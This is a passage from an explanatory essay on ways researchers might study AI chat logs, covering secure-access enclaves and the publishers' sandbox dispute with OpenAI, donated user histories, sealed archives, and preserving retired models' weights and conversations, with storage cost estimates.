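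Secure access means approved researchers work with the records on the lab's computers and take away only results that someone has checked for private information. National statistics offices have long offered this for tax and census data. A researcher could check the figures from Heron's lab by regrading the replies in a random sample of conversations.

Such access can go badly when the two sides are opponents, as in the Times case. To let the publishers search its training data, OpenAI set up a "sandbox" of its own laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, and that its engineers later erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI says the publishers had asked for the change that caused the loss, that the loss affected only a temporary drive,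 and that the publishers could run the searches again.

OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in the logs. A researcher who doesn't know what a field means can draw the wrong conclusion from genuine data. A good arrangement for access would therefore include a description of every dataset, a record of what the lab had deleted or replaced, and staff who could answer questions.

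Secure access still lets strangers read private conversations. OpenAI made this point in its brief, and it applies to university researchers as well as to a newspaper's lawyers. But secure access intrudes on privacy much less than publication would, because the researchers can sign confidentiality agreements and lose their access if they try to identify anyone. Readers would have to trust the researchers' account unless a rival team could apply to examine the same sample.

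### Donated conversations

Users can also download their own histories and give them to researchers. A donor can explain what happened after a chat, such as whether she followed Heron's advice, which no log would show. Donors are rarely typical users, so researchers can learn from their chats what can happen, but not how often it does.

A single user's conversation history can still matter a great deal. In August 2025, the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and their complaint quoted extensively from his conversations with ChatGPT. Unlike a statistic, the excerpts let the public judge specific replies. They couldn't show how many other users might be in similar distress, but OpenAI published a rough estimate of that number two months later.

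### Sealed archives and retired models

A sealed archive would keep logs for future readers and let nobody see them now. The United States does this with its census. Individual answers stay closed for 72 years, and the law protects them from courts as well as the public.

The main argument for an archive is historical. More than a billion people use AI, and their conversations may be one of the best records of how they worked, learned and worried in the 2020s. After a lab retires a closed model, old logs may also be the only way for outsiders to check whether it showed a troubling behaviour later found in its successors.

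Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. A forum post, *Model Weight Preservation is not enough*, argues that it should also save as many conversations as possible and record which model took part in each, mainly for the sake of the models' welfare. If a model can have experiences, they might belong to a particular conversation, and keeping only the weights would be like keeping a robot's design while scrapping every robot built from it. Someone with the text, the weights and the software could later resume the conversation where it stopped.

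Unlike the welfare argument, the historical one doesn't depend on an unsettled question about consciousness. A historian would want both old weights, which show what a model could have said, and logs, which show what people asked it and what it told them. The post quotes Bostrom, who lists historical records and repeating research among the other benefits of storage, and suggests that storage might reasonably take up about 0.1% of a lab's budget for running AI.

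Storing text would cost much less than that. If Heron held a billion conversations a day of 2,000 tokens each, a year's worth would fill about 2.9 million gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, one copy would cost about $700,000 a year to store. A lab that spent $20 billion a year running its models would have $20 million under Bostrom's rule, enough for several copies and a good deal of security.

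Keeping the archive sealed would be harder. The publishers obtained conversations that OpenAI had collected for its own purposes, and other litigants would surely ask for an archive if they knew it existed. It would also attract thieves. Without a law like the one that protects census records, a lab couldn't honestly promise its users that the archive would stay closed for decades.

Users who want their chats erased have a stronger claim than either a future historian or a model whose capacity for experience is uncertain. One commenter on the post suggested letting Claude's users choose to have their conversations saved or made public. Such an archive would be a poor sample of how people used AI, but a lab could start it now and keep each conversation with the weights and software of the model used.
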